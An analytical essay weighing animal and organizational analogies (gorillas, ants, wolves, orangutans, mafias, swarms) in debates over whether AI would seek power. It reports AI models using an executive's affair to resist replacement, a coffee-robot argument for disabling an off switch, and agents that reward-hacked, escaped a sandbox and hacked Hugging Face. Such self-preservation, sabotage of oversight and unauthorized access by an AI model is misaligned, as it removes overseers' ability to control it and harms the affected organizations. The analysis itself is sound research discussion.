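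The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used cats and emus to attack the step from intelligence to power in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Suppose Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into a carrier. He can model the cat's behavior and think up ways to persuade it, but his enormous advantage in intelligence won't help if the cat doesn't want to go in. Cegłowski anticipates the complaint that he chose a disabled man, and replies that an AI would also lack a body at first and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He then swaps in Albert Einstein, who was physically strong, and argues that Einstein would have to resort to brute force, in which case the cat "could do pretty well for itself". His last example is from the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed.

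These cases do show that a much more intelligent party can't always make a less intelligent one do a particular thing at a particular moment. People who imagine a superintelligence that could talk anyone into anything assume otherwise, and Cegłowski is right that nobody has shown such persuasion to be possible.

Bostrom's claim still holds, however, because it was about the gorillas' fate, and people can control the conditions of an animal's life without being able to make it obey. The owner of a cat that won't get into its carrier still decides what it eats, whether it has kittens and whether it stays in the house. The emus had no say in how much land the farmers cleared, even after the soldiers left.

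The cat may also be a poor stand-in for a person. Unlike cats, people can be swayed by a salary or an argument from an AI system, and they can organize against a threat. Since 2016, developers have also given AI agents tools, so an agent can now run commands on a computer without first persuading anyone.

### What if the gap were as large as between humans and ants?

Comparisons with ants assume a far larger difference than comparisons with gorillas. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes that difference as given and asks what instructions ants should have given if they had somehow been able to make humans serve their interests, as the ants themselves understood them.

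Conitzer answers with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, people build bridges for the colony and kill anteaters with spears. They never study anything else, so when a disease strikes they don't know what to do. In the second, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

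Later memoirs describe attempts to allow science without the farms. In one, people may only inform the ants, who can't understand what an infection is. In another, people may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It sends some ants off at close to the speed of light, though nobody can check with the ants whether they wanted this.

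In the memoirs, the ants face a trade-off. If they restrict humans to what ants can understand, they lose most of the help humans could give, and if they lift the restriction, they can no longer judge what the humans are doing for them. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory way out. He assumes that the humans would follow the ants' instructions, and he grants that real ants could never have brought this about and that humans, unlike AI, were not created by those they serve. The thought experiment therefore illustrates a difficulty that would remain even if AI did as it was told, provided the gap between AI and humans is as large as the one between humans and ants, but it is not evidence that AI will escape control.

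People disagree about whether it would be that large. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas we can and already know a good deal about minds in general. Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, and he notes that people have gained little intuitive grasp of quantum physics in a century. Hanson's point gives us good reason to think we wouldn't be as lost as ants. But a general understanding of minds may not be enough to check a particular plan, just as knowing how a chess program works doesn't tell a beginner why it gave up a rook. Conitzer also considers AI that is vastly superior only in some respects, such as speed or engineering. The ant comparison would be of little use there, because such an AI could be deadly without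 being incomprehensible.

The ant comparison is also used to argue that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with people, since people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) says people don't trade with ants because they can't tell them what they want done or make a deal with them, even though ants could do useful work. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and might work for $5. It could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, for which human cleaners charge around $35 an hour, and it would be even better at cleaning the insides of pipes. AI systems can talk to us, so the communication problem wouldn't prevent trade with them. However, Grace concedes that people may eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer people.

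### Bees, and what happens when they stop being useful

Bees are the most hopeful of these comparisons. People could wipe out honeybees but instead house them and treat their diseases, because bees make honey and pollinate crops. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides mutualism, and some writers argue that a powerful AI might likewise find humans worth keeping, even if its goals differed from ours. They add that people mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton, and that greater ability would make it easier to cooperate with other species or avoid them, as well as to kill them.

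They are right that ability alone doesn't decide the outcome, but that doesn't show that AI would treat humans well about as often as one species leaves another alone in nature. A species that is ignored can also still be harmed, since people have destroyed rainforest species they never thought about.

The bee comparison also depends on there being no better substitute for the bees. Let *B* be the benefit an AI gets from having humans do some job and *C* the cost of keeping them, and let *b* and *c* be the benefit and cost of the best machine for the same job. The AI's self-interest favors humans only while

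*B* − *C* > *b* − *c*

As machines improve, *b* rises or *c* falls, and the inequality can reverse even if humans do the job as well as before.

This is roughly what happened to horses. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* quotes Bostrom's observation that carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive. Then cars and tractors took over the work, and the number of working horses collapsed, although a horse could still pull as much as before. People keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy riding, racing or owning them. Once a species is no longer useful, its treatment depends on what the more powerful party cares about and how else that party could use the land and food.

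Grace notes that AI could become very powerful well before it can do everything people do, and that humans might remain useful in various niches for a while. The mutualism in the bee reply could protect people during that period, but it gives no reason to expect protection afterward.

### Which premises the animals support

With the vague terms replaced, the argument needs four premises. The first three support the conclusion that humans would depend on AI, and the fourth is needed to conclude that this would go badly.

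1. **People control the fate of gorillas because people can learn from one another, build up knowledge and act together.** The animal comparisons and human history support this well.

2. **AI systems, alone or together, will become better than people at the tasks by which people keep control.** No fact about gorillas or ants bears on this. The evidence has to come from measuring what AI systems can do, against people who also have AI tools.

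3. **Those systems will be able to turn their abilities into power over people who resist.** Gorillas show that one species can gain such power over another, and elephants show that intelligence doesn't guarantee it. How likely it is for AI depends on what access and resources people give the systems, and on whether people can still shut them down.

4. **The systems will pursue goals that conflict with human interests.** Bees and horses show how much depends on the goals of the stronger party. Those were human goals, though, and they came from human evolution and culture, perhaps along with a drive to dominate. Notes from the Circus accepts that a system pursuing a goal might resist being shut down, but objects that this doesn't show that any particular model has a stable goal. The essay cites experiments that Anthropic reported in June 2025, in which models in fictional companies sometimes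 used knowledge of an executive's affair to try to prevent their own replacement. The researchers had deliberately limited the models' options to failure or harm, so the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

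## Checking the facts about the animal: wolf packs and the drive to dominate

The gorilla comparison can make it seem obvious that a more powerful AI would want to be in charge. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading computing prize, for his work on neural networks, thinks people assume this because they generalize from themselves. In a 2019 Scientific American opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that we tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. They wrote that intelligence only supplies the means to a goal and no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. They added that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

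LeCun and Zador supported this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the males occasionally fight. They concluded that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

LeCun later gave a simpler version on social media, writing that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate because we are a social species with a hierarchy, and that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives. He said orangutans are very clever but lack the drive because they are not social. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that he expects humans to keep setting the agenda even after AI becomes more intelligent than they are. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that he held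 much the same view in February 2026. He said machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", and "of course, we won't do that."

Written out, the later argument has five steps:

1. Wolves, baboons and chimpanzees have a drive to dominate, and orangutans do not.
2. Wolves, baboons and chimpanzees are social species, and orangutans are not.
3. So the drive comes from social life and not from intelligence.
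4. AI systems did not evolve as social animals, so they will lack the drive unless people build it in.
5. So AI systems will not try to take control from people.

Zoologists can check the first two steps without knowing anything about AI.

### Where the alpha wolf came from

In the popular picture of a wolf pack, an "alpha" fights its way to the top and rules the others by force. The biologist L. David Mech traces this idea to a 1947 study of captive wolves by Rudolf Schenkel, which he has made available in English (Mech, in *Schenkel’s Classic Wolf Behavior Study Available in English*). Mech himself used the term "alpha" in a well-known 1970 book. He later spent years trying to get the book taken out of print and succeeded in 2022, according to Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?*

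Mech (1999), in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, traces the mistake to research on captive wolves. Researchers had typically put wolves from different places together in an enclosure, and these strangers formed a hierarchy. A wild pack is usually a family, with a breeding pair and their offspring from the past one to three years. The young wolves leave to look for mates and try to start their own packs, so a wolf normally reaches the top of a pack by becoming a parent. Mech compares studying captive packs to understand wild ones with studying people in refugee camps to understand human families.

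Mech spent 13 summers with a wild pack on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, which grew so used to him that he could watch from as close as a meter. He saw no contests for dominance, but he often saw wolves submit to each other, for example by crouching or licking the other wolf's mouth. In the summers of 1990 and 1991 he counted 80 such interactions among three adults. In 78 of them, the breeding female deferred to the breeding male, or an old female deferred to one of that pair. The order was very consistent, but it gave the male less control than the word "alpha" suggests. When Mech threw the male a hare, the breeding female snatched it from his mouth and he did not try to get it back.

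Mech accepts that parents dominate their young, but he thinks calling them alphas adds nothing to calling them parents and falsely implies a rigid hierarchy based on force.

### How far the correction goes

Doug Smith, who led Yellowstone's wolf program for nearly three decades, says that packs there do have a dominance hierarchy, although people sometimes overcorrect and say that wild wolves have none. He told Heinz (2026), in *Wolves Putting The Smackdown On Each Other*, that the top positions are fairly fixed and the lower ones more fluid, and that once in a while a lower wolf fights a leader. Some Yellowstone packs are also unusually large, including one that reached 37 wolves in 2001. In big packs, several females may breed and compete for the chance, and the biologist David Ausband thinks "alpha" is a fair word in those cases. Outsiders can also take over, and *Breeding displacement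 in gray wolves (Canis lupus)* describes three Yellowstone males that seized the breeding position in a neighboring pack.

Putting strangers together, Mech's explanation for hierarchies among captive wolves, can't be the only cause, because a hierarchy also formed in a family pack. Cafazzo, Lazzaroni and Marshall-Pescini (2016), in *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves*, analyzed 19 animals in a Czech zoo, nearly all of them born into the pack. They recorded which wolves submitted to which and found a single ranking, in which a wolf that outranked another also outranked every wolf below that one. The siblings alone also formed such a ranking.

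It may also matter that the zoo wolves couldn't leave. Some of the males were almost five years old, whereas nearly all wild wolves have left home by age three. During the study the keepers removed one female because another had badly injured her, and a male because the whole pack kept mobbing him. In the wild, both of the removed wolves might have left on their own.

LeCun is right, then, that wolves have dominance relations. But how much they fight over rank seems to depend on whether they can leave the pack, how many of them are breeding, and how much food there is. Mech found that wolves rarely displayed dominance except over food, when parents used it to control which of their offspring ate. Smith likewise says that plentiful food keeps a pack fairly peaceful. A fixed drive alone can't easily explain this, and at least some of the time wolves seem to use dominance to get something else.

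### Male orangutans compete for dominance too

LeCun's argument depends more on the orangutan than on the wolf, because the orangutan is his example of a clever animal without the drive to dominate. It is a poor example, at least for males.

Adult male orangutans come in two forms. Flanged males have large cheek pads and a throat sac that lets them make loud "long calls". They can be twice the size of unflanged males, who can still father young. Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, report that flanged males are dominant over unflanged ones, and that flanged males either avoid or fight each other. At their site on Borneo, a second male sometimes met a male and female who were already together. The newcomer displaced an unflanged male in 60% of these encounters and a flanged male in 10%, and no unflanged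 male displaced a flanged one.

The fights can be serious. Van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males*, followed a different Bornean population for 15 years. Eight males grew flanges in that time, and all eight then had fresh facial scars or damaged fingers or toes within a year.

On Sumatra, one flanged male orangutan may dominate an area for years. When a lesser flanged male calls to attract females, he may also attract the dominant male, who is likely to chase him off. Dunkel, Arora and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, discuss the idea that males there benefit from staying unflanged until they have a chance to take over. At their Sumatran site, only one male grew flanges in 58 male-years of observation (a male-year is one unflanged male observed for one year), compared with four in 35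 male-years on Borneo. The samples are small, and the study doesn't show that dominance causes the delay.

LeCun is partly right about how orangutans live. They have no stable group that one animal could rule, and Scott and colleagues saw only six interactions between flanged males in seven years. On Borneo, van Noordwijk and colleagues found that rank among flanged males kept shifting and poorly predicted which males fathered young. But a mostly solitary male can still compete for dominance whenever he meets a rival. The 2019 article mentioned that male orangutans fight over females, but LeCun's later version left this out.

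Surroundings matter for orangutans, as they do for wolves. At Camp Leakey on Borneo, where people put out food for them, the most successful male fathered an average of 57% of the young in a five-year period, compared with 33% at two fully wild sites. Scott and colleagues suggest that the feeding stations drew many females to one place, where a single male could keep rivals away from them.

### What survives the correction

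Male orangutans compete for dominance without living in groups, which undermines LeCun's claim that the drive to dominate comes from social life. Competition for mates is a better explanation because it accounts for both male orangutans and male elephants. LeCun and Zador proposed something close to this in 2019.

This correction barely weakens LeCun's view of AI, because AI systems don't compete for mates either. Other evidence also supports his claim about intelligence. Hens have a pecking order, so an animal doesn't need much intelligence to compete for rank. Male and female orangutans are presumably about equally intelligent, yet LeCun and Zador report fights only among the males. This comparison is better evidence than one between wolves and orangutans, which differ in many other ways.

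There is good support for the claims that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate and that AI systems lack the evolutionary history that produced one in animals. (Whether they might pick up a similar drive by learning from human writing is a separate question.) But it doesn't follow that an AI without this drive won't try to take control.

The formula used earlier for warfarin shows why. Let M be the claim that an AI system has an animal-like drive to dominate, and Q the claim that it tries to gain power over people. LeCun gives good reasons to think P(M) is low, so let it be 0.02, and let P(Q|M) be 0.9. If a system without the drive has a 1% chance of seeking power, P(Q) is about 0.03. If that chance is 30%, P(Q) is about 0.31. These numbers are invented, but with P(M) this low, P(Q) depends almost entirely on what a system *without* the drive would do. LeCun used his animal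 examples to explain where the drive comes from, so they are very little help in estimating how likely a system without it is to seek power.

### Power as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom later developed the idea, now called instrumental convergence. On this view, a system could seek power without an instinct for it, much as a person may want money without enjoying it for its own sake.

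*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the public argument among researchers that the 2019 article started. Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. He argued that such a robot could have a reason to stop people from switching it off even with "no desire for power" and "no built-in survival instinct" (quoted by the French site Parlons Futur). He called this a simple mathematical observation.

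Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, its expected score is 1. A robot that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch.

LeCun's remedy is to design AI so that it doesn't behave like this. AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit", he wrote in a post quoted by Futurism. In the coffee example, the designers could subtract a penalty *c* from the score for disabling the switch. If *p* is the chance of being switched off, disabling the switch pays only when

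*c* < *p*

so a penalty of 0.1 would be enough here. But it would also have to cover every other way of avoiding shutdown, such as hiding from the owner or talking them out of it. If the designers overlook one of these, the robot still has a reason to use it. "Simply" seems too optimistic, though nothing in the example shows that the task is impossible.

The example also assumes that the robot looks for the best possible plan, but a trained system may not. TurnTrout, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that both sides missed the real question of how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for the goals an AI might have, or that training will produce a system that seeks power.

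*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. A lot of money would help most people with most of their plans, but few organize their lives around getting it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much in ordinary cases. We often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether a medical degree or a pilot's license gives someone more power depends on what they hope to do. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This exception is worrying because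 those are the agents whose behavior people most need to predict.

### Whether AI goals are narrow

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" misleads people because they use it for two different things. He describes an animal's goals as drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and a strong urge to survive, while an AI system's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context, and the system does nothing when nobody is using it. He adds that an animal's behavior affects whether its genes spread or disappear, whereas a deployed language model has no such stake in whether it deceives anyone.

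The point about genes is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to be selfish in the way animals are. It doesn't answer Russell, whose robot has no genes to spread and whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A possible answer to Russell is that a robot's goal can be narrow. If the goal ends when the coffee arrives and the robot gives no weight to anything later, it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off that evening, and it would gain little from taking over the building.

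A system can still cause trouble while pursuing a narrow goal. One of Boudry's readers objected in the comments that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is growing quickly. Another pointed to an incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the reader's account is right, the agents gained unauthorized access without needing a lasting drive for power. The incident doesn't show that they would have gone on to seek power for its own sake.

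Boudry's argument is therefore strongest for systems that do short tasks and then stop. It gets weaker as developers build agents that work for weeks, keep notes and have broad instructions such as "run this business profitably". How narrow AI goals will be depends partly on choices that companies have yet to make, so facts about today's chatbots aren't enough to determine it.

### Einstein and the clever staff member

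Business Insider reported that LeCun also told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even among humans, and gave Albert Einstein as an example. Einstein does show that a brilliant person need not want to rule. In 1952 he turned down an offer to become president of Israel, although the post was largely ceremonial.

But believers in instrumental convergence claim that power is useful to beings that want other things, not that every intelligent being enjoys it. Einstein's main goal required very little power, since he could do physics with a salary and some paper. When he wanted something that only a government could provide, he did seek influence. In 1939 he signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urging support for American research. He used modest, legal means, which is some comfort, but as one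 man he had no realistic way of taking over a government.

LeCun also compares AI to a leader's staff. He points out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than they are, and that most of these advisers don't try to take the leader's job. He says people will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

Some staff do take over. The Frankish kings left more and more of the government to officials called mayors of the palace, and in 751 one of these officials, Pepin, deposed the king and took the throne. Still, LeCun is right that most advisers don't take over. Some don't want the top job, but several other things hold them back too, and we need to ask whether each would hold back an AI system.

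| What keeps staff in place | How it works on a person | Whether it would work on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A disloyal aide can be fined or sent to prison | Only indirectly, by punishing the company that built or runs the system |
| Pay | The aide would lose a salary and a career | Only if the system wants something that people can give or withhold |
| Dependence | The aide needs colleagues, and would need many allies to take over | Yes, while people supply its chips and electricity and it can't run elsewhere |
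| Similar abilities | The leader's other advisers can see what the aide is doing and stop it | Yes, while people can understand and check its work |

Law and pay carry over poorly to AI systems, because both depend on an aide having a life outside the job that can go better or worse. Dependence on people carries over well for now, because AI systems need data centers and people run those. However, a human aide who wants to seize power has to persuade others to join, and any of them might refuse or inform the leader. An AI system that can run many copies of itself might need fewer human accomplices, if the copies cooperate.

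The similarity in abilities may be the most important and the easiest to overlook. A president's cleverest adviser is only somewhat cleverer than the second cleverest, and both have human limits, such as needing sleep. LeCun's comparison is reasonable for an AI system that is a little more capable than the people checking its work. But he applies it to systems that will surpass humans in every domain, which no leader's adviser has ever done.

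## Asking what holds a group together: mafias, swarms and firms

AI developers now run thousands of agents, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents coordinated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Commentators compared the agents with gangs, tribes and bee colonies. To judge such a comparison, we need to know why the members of the gang, tribe or colony cooperate, because the comparison holds only if the agents cooperate for the same reason.

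*The AI Pandora’s Box is open*, a 2026 column in South Africa's Sunday Times, described agents that had "ganged up together like the Crips and the Bloods" to escape from a test environment. The comparison gets the gangs wrong, as comparisons to wolf packs often get wolves wrong. The Crips and the Bloods are rival street gangs from Los Angeles, and the Bloods formed largely to defend themselves against the Crips. They would better suit the "turf wars" that Anthropic saw between agents, which the column also mentions. *AI извън контрол* ("AI out of control"), a Bulgarian article in 24 Chasa, instead compared the agents to a secret service, with agents handing out jobs such as coordinator, recruiter and code clerk. But nobody had ordered these agents to organize, whereas a secret service takes its orders from a state.

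### What sustains a mafia

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that the Mafia is a business that sells protection. If a cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat, both may pay a mafioso to guarantee the sale, because he can punish whoever breaks the deal. The business relies on violence and reputation, often recruits through kinship, and does best where people can't count on the courts. AI agents have substitutes for some of the things the Mafia relies on.

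A mafioso's guarantee is worth buying because he can back it with violence. AI agents can't injure one another, but some can stop each other's work. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents that worked for different people shared a computing budget. Agents running GPT or Qwen models killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while those running Claude Opus 5 never did. Trials with such interference usually produced better overall results than trials of the same scenario without it, so force may have helped the agents coordinate. It's unclear whether the threat of force would work, though, because a person gives in to a threat to protect his life or livelihood, and an agent about to finish its only task may have nothing comparable to protect.

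A mafioso with a reputation for violence doesn't need to use much of it. But others have to be able to recognize whose reputation it is, which is hard when an AI agent exists for one task and any copy can sign any name. Agents could solve this by keeping lasting identities, or the model's reputation could stand in for each copy's.

Mafiosi find relatives easier to vet than strangers, and relatives find it harder to desert, although a Mafia "family" is not simply a biological one. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are more alike than any relatives. This may help one copy predict another, but it doesn't make them loyal. When Paliskara and colleagues assigned copies to different users, the copies often got in each other's way.

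Gambetta traced the Sicilian Mafia to the nineteenth century, when the end of feudalism let many more people own and trade property but few of them trusted the state to protect it. AI agents can't take each other to court either. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) point out that norms, reputation and law restrain people, but agents have no such "social fabric" yet. They compare this with Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant strife because no common power keeps them in check. If agents with many different owners start trading under such conditions, Gambetta's account predicts that some will pay for a guarantor. This prediction is worth testing, but it has little to do with agents on one company's servers, because their developer can shut them all down if it notices them, a power no Italian court had over the Mafia.

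Mafias also depend on silence. The software developer Martin Fowler remarked in *Fragments* (2026) that none of the agents in the July incident had thought to "rat the others out". A mafioso keeps quiet out of loyalty or fear, but an agent may keep quiet because nobody gave it the task of reporting. An agent that reports nothing to humans may still object to what the group is doing. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, quotes a log in which one of the agents produced the words "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

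The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. Prosecutors persuade mafiosi to inform by offering them shorter sentences and protection, and it isn't obvious that either would matter to an agent. But a developer can read the agents' messages and can train or instruct them to report what they see, which the police can't do with mafiosi.

### Civilization, tribe, swarm or security failure

In the most widely read account of the incident, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that three "secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI, each after the previous one collapsed. He likened two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. An OpenAI researcher known as roon called the term "apt and correct" because the models had developed technology in joint projects and engaged in forms of trade, according to The Blaze's *Now they're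 saying the AIs built 'secret civilizations'* (2026). Large engineering companies also do these things, so they would count as civilizations by that standard.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Michael Morris (2026) prefers to call the agents a tribe. He explains that ants and birds in a swarm respond to their neighbors, without a leader or a shared script, and that humans evolved three further habits. Humans imitate their peers, which produces norms. They emulate people with prestige, which produces ideals and sacrifices for the group. And they preserve the ways of the past, which produces institutions. Morris sees all three habits in the agents' logs. For example, he reports that the agents set up identity badges after impostors began posting messages.

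Others just use the word "swarm". The AI safety researcher David Krueger told CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, that agents in a swarm are like bees, which all work for the hive and may even be "better viewed as having one single mind". In the same article he compares the agents to prison inmates whose handcuffs have come off. Bees serve the hive by nature, whereas inmates have their own reasons for wanting to get out. Only the inmate comparison gives a prominent role to the guard who removed the handcuffs.

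Many security-minded critics think no comparison with living things is needed here. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who laughed at the term "civilizations" and blamed elementary mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its computers. Newport argues that a company that lets agents take thousands of steps without supervision should expect unpredictable behavior and pay for the damage.

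| Description | What it predicts | Whom it makes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization | Agents pass knowledge on to later agents and rebuild after a setback | Chiefly the agents, with the humans "in the dark" |
| Tribe | Agents follow shared norms, make sacrifices for the group and check who belongs to it | The group, and whoever should have governed it |
| Swarm | Agents follow those around them, and removing any one of them changes little | No single agent, so whoever released them |
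| Security failure | Agents misuse the access they have, and stop when the company takes it away | The company |

Some of these predictions can be tested against each other. Morris says that a swarm will follow a few compromised members "off a cliff", so a researcher could plant agents that give bad advice and see whether the rest follow them or first check who they are. Tightening security would be a weak test. If the behavior stopped, that would fit the security description, but it would also fit the tribe description, because a tribe can't organize if its members can't reach each other. Venkatesh Rao makes a similar point in an AI-assisted newsletter post, where he notes that an ant trail is more than a chemical spill even though ants lay it with ordinary chemicals.

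One weakness in Morris's account is his claim that the agents' culture emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as human culture. Patel reports that OpenAI had been training the model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seems impossible. This training explains much of the cooperation without any tribal instincts. It doesn't explain all of it, since the agents had separate tasks and no manager, and it wasn't obvious that a model would cooperate well under those conditions.

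The sceptics have made mistakes too. Newport first explained the swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one agent splits its task among helpers. On September 1 he added the correction that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent agents. Their finding each other is therefore more surprising than his first version suggested.

All four descriptions also rest on logs that are hard to interpret. Newport notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. There were far too many logs for people to read, and Rao reports that METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, gave much of the reading to AI agents. It found that these agents would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose log they were analyzing. METR worried that this had made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

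Rao usefully divides the dispute into three claims. The agents clearly made plans, and they seem to have organized themselves to a considerable degree, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own. People who say "civilization" tend to assume that the planning and self-organization imply such a goal, while people who say "security failure" tend to reject the goal and then assume that this rules out self-organization too.

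### Whether human terms excuse the company

In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objects that words such as "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget that OpenAI failed to use proper safeguards and had spotted warning signs months earlier. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she writes. OpenAI's own investigation pointed to extreme persistence and "reward hacking" (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). Neither requires an agent to feel loyalty or fear death. Olson also dislikes the word "labs" because it makes companies raising billions of dollars sound like scientific institutions.

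Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher whom Marcus quotes, agrees that Patel's language distracts from lax security. He adds that it may lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. He is right to object to Patel's remarks about what the agents felt, since nobody has shown that they felt anything. But Seth also says that agents don't figure anything out and simply follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". This is also an analogy, and a poor way to predict what agents will do. Someone who knew only how water runs downhill wouldn't expect one agent to leave a message for another, or the second to change its plan after reading it.

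In a reply that Olson quotes, Patel says he sees no value in avoiding the language of intention when a behavior is "difficult to make sense of" without it. One of Newport's readers gave a good example of such language, saying that the agents might not have done many of the things they did if they hadn't "believed" that a checker would look at how they got their answers. A researcher could test this by changing what the agents read about the checker, without first deciding whether they have beliefs in the full human sense.

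Hurley (2026) mapped the dispute in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* and found that where people work doesn't predict which side they take. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop words like "self-sacrificing", while her colleague Henry Shevlin warns that people who think of AI systems as mere tools will underestimate how active and capable they are.

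For Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the coordination is the alarming part. Clark, in *Import AI 471*, singles out the way the agents communicated and what he calls their selflessness. He fears that AI systems are both faster than people and better at coordinating. He also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. (That figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring such a distance.)

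Clark's worry still applies if we don't assume that agents have feelings. "Selflessness" can mean that an agent used up its own chance of completing its task to help other agents. The comparison with human sacrifice is then misleading. A person who dies for a cause gives up everything, so few people do it and armies work hard to prepare them for it. An agent near the end of its run gives up very little, so its act is much less heroic than a soldier's, but a group of agents might be able to rely on such acts far more often.

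The human terms may shift blame, as Olson says, but in one case they clearly didn't. Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* describes the agents as organizing like a human collective and still blames the industry's "profit-hungry recklessness". Patel himself calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and says that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about its scoring. These are only a few writers, and finding out how most readers react would take experiments. But we can consistently say that agents conspired and hold their developer liable. Courts often make an employer pay for what its employees do at work, even though employees have intentions of their own.

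### Firms and other organizations

In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Alexandre Variengien (2026) proposes an organization, such as an employer, as the comparison for AI copies that act together. People use "an AI" to mean a set of weights, a single running copy, or a character such as Claude that several models share. Variengien argues that none of these uses makes clear what it would mean for an AI to have power, or who the other party would be if we made a deal with one.

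The comparison is appealing partly because we already talk about what a company wants without supposing that each employee wants it or that the company feels anything. An airline may be trying to drive a rival out of business while most of its staff are thinking about their pay. We can therefore discuss a group's goals without settling the question that divides Patel from Seth. Tom Slee's *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* likewise treats a corporation's intelligence and agency as spread out, as in an ant colony.

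However, Variengien's organizations range from freelancers to social movements and nation-states, which hold together for different reasons. A company pays its staff and can dismiss them, while a movement relies largely on shared beliefs. We can therefore predict very little from "AI agents are like an organization" without knowing which kind of organization is meant. Pay and dismissal apply poorly to agents, for the same reasons as in the comparison with a president's staff, but division of labor and management apply well because developers deliberately build both into teams of agents. Variengien thinks that much depends on which notion of self AI systems adopt. An agent that treats every copy of its model as itself might cooperate in situations where an agent that identifies with its own task would not.

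Organizations can also fail when nobody in them intends harm, as NASA did when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to respond to an emergency when they think others have noticed it too, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. Teams of AI agents might have the same problem if the comparison with organizations is sound.

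### Teams that leave safety to someone else

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge hospital patients who may have sepsis, which kills patients in the scenario if the program misses it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

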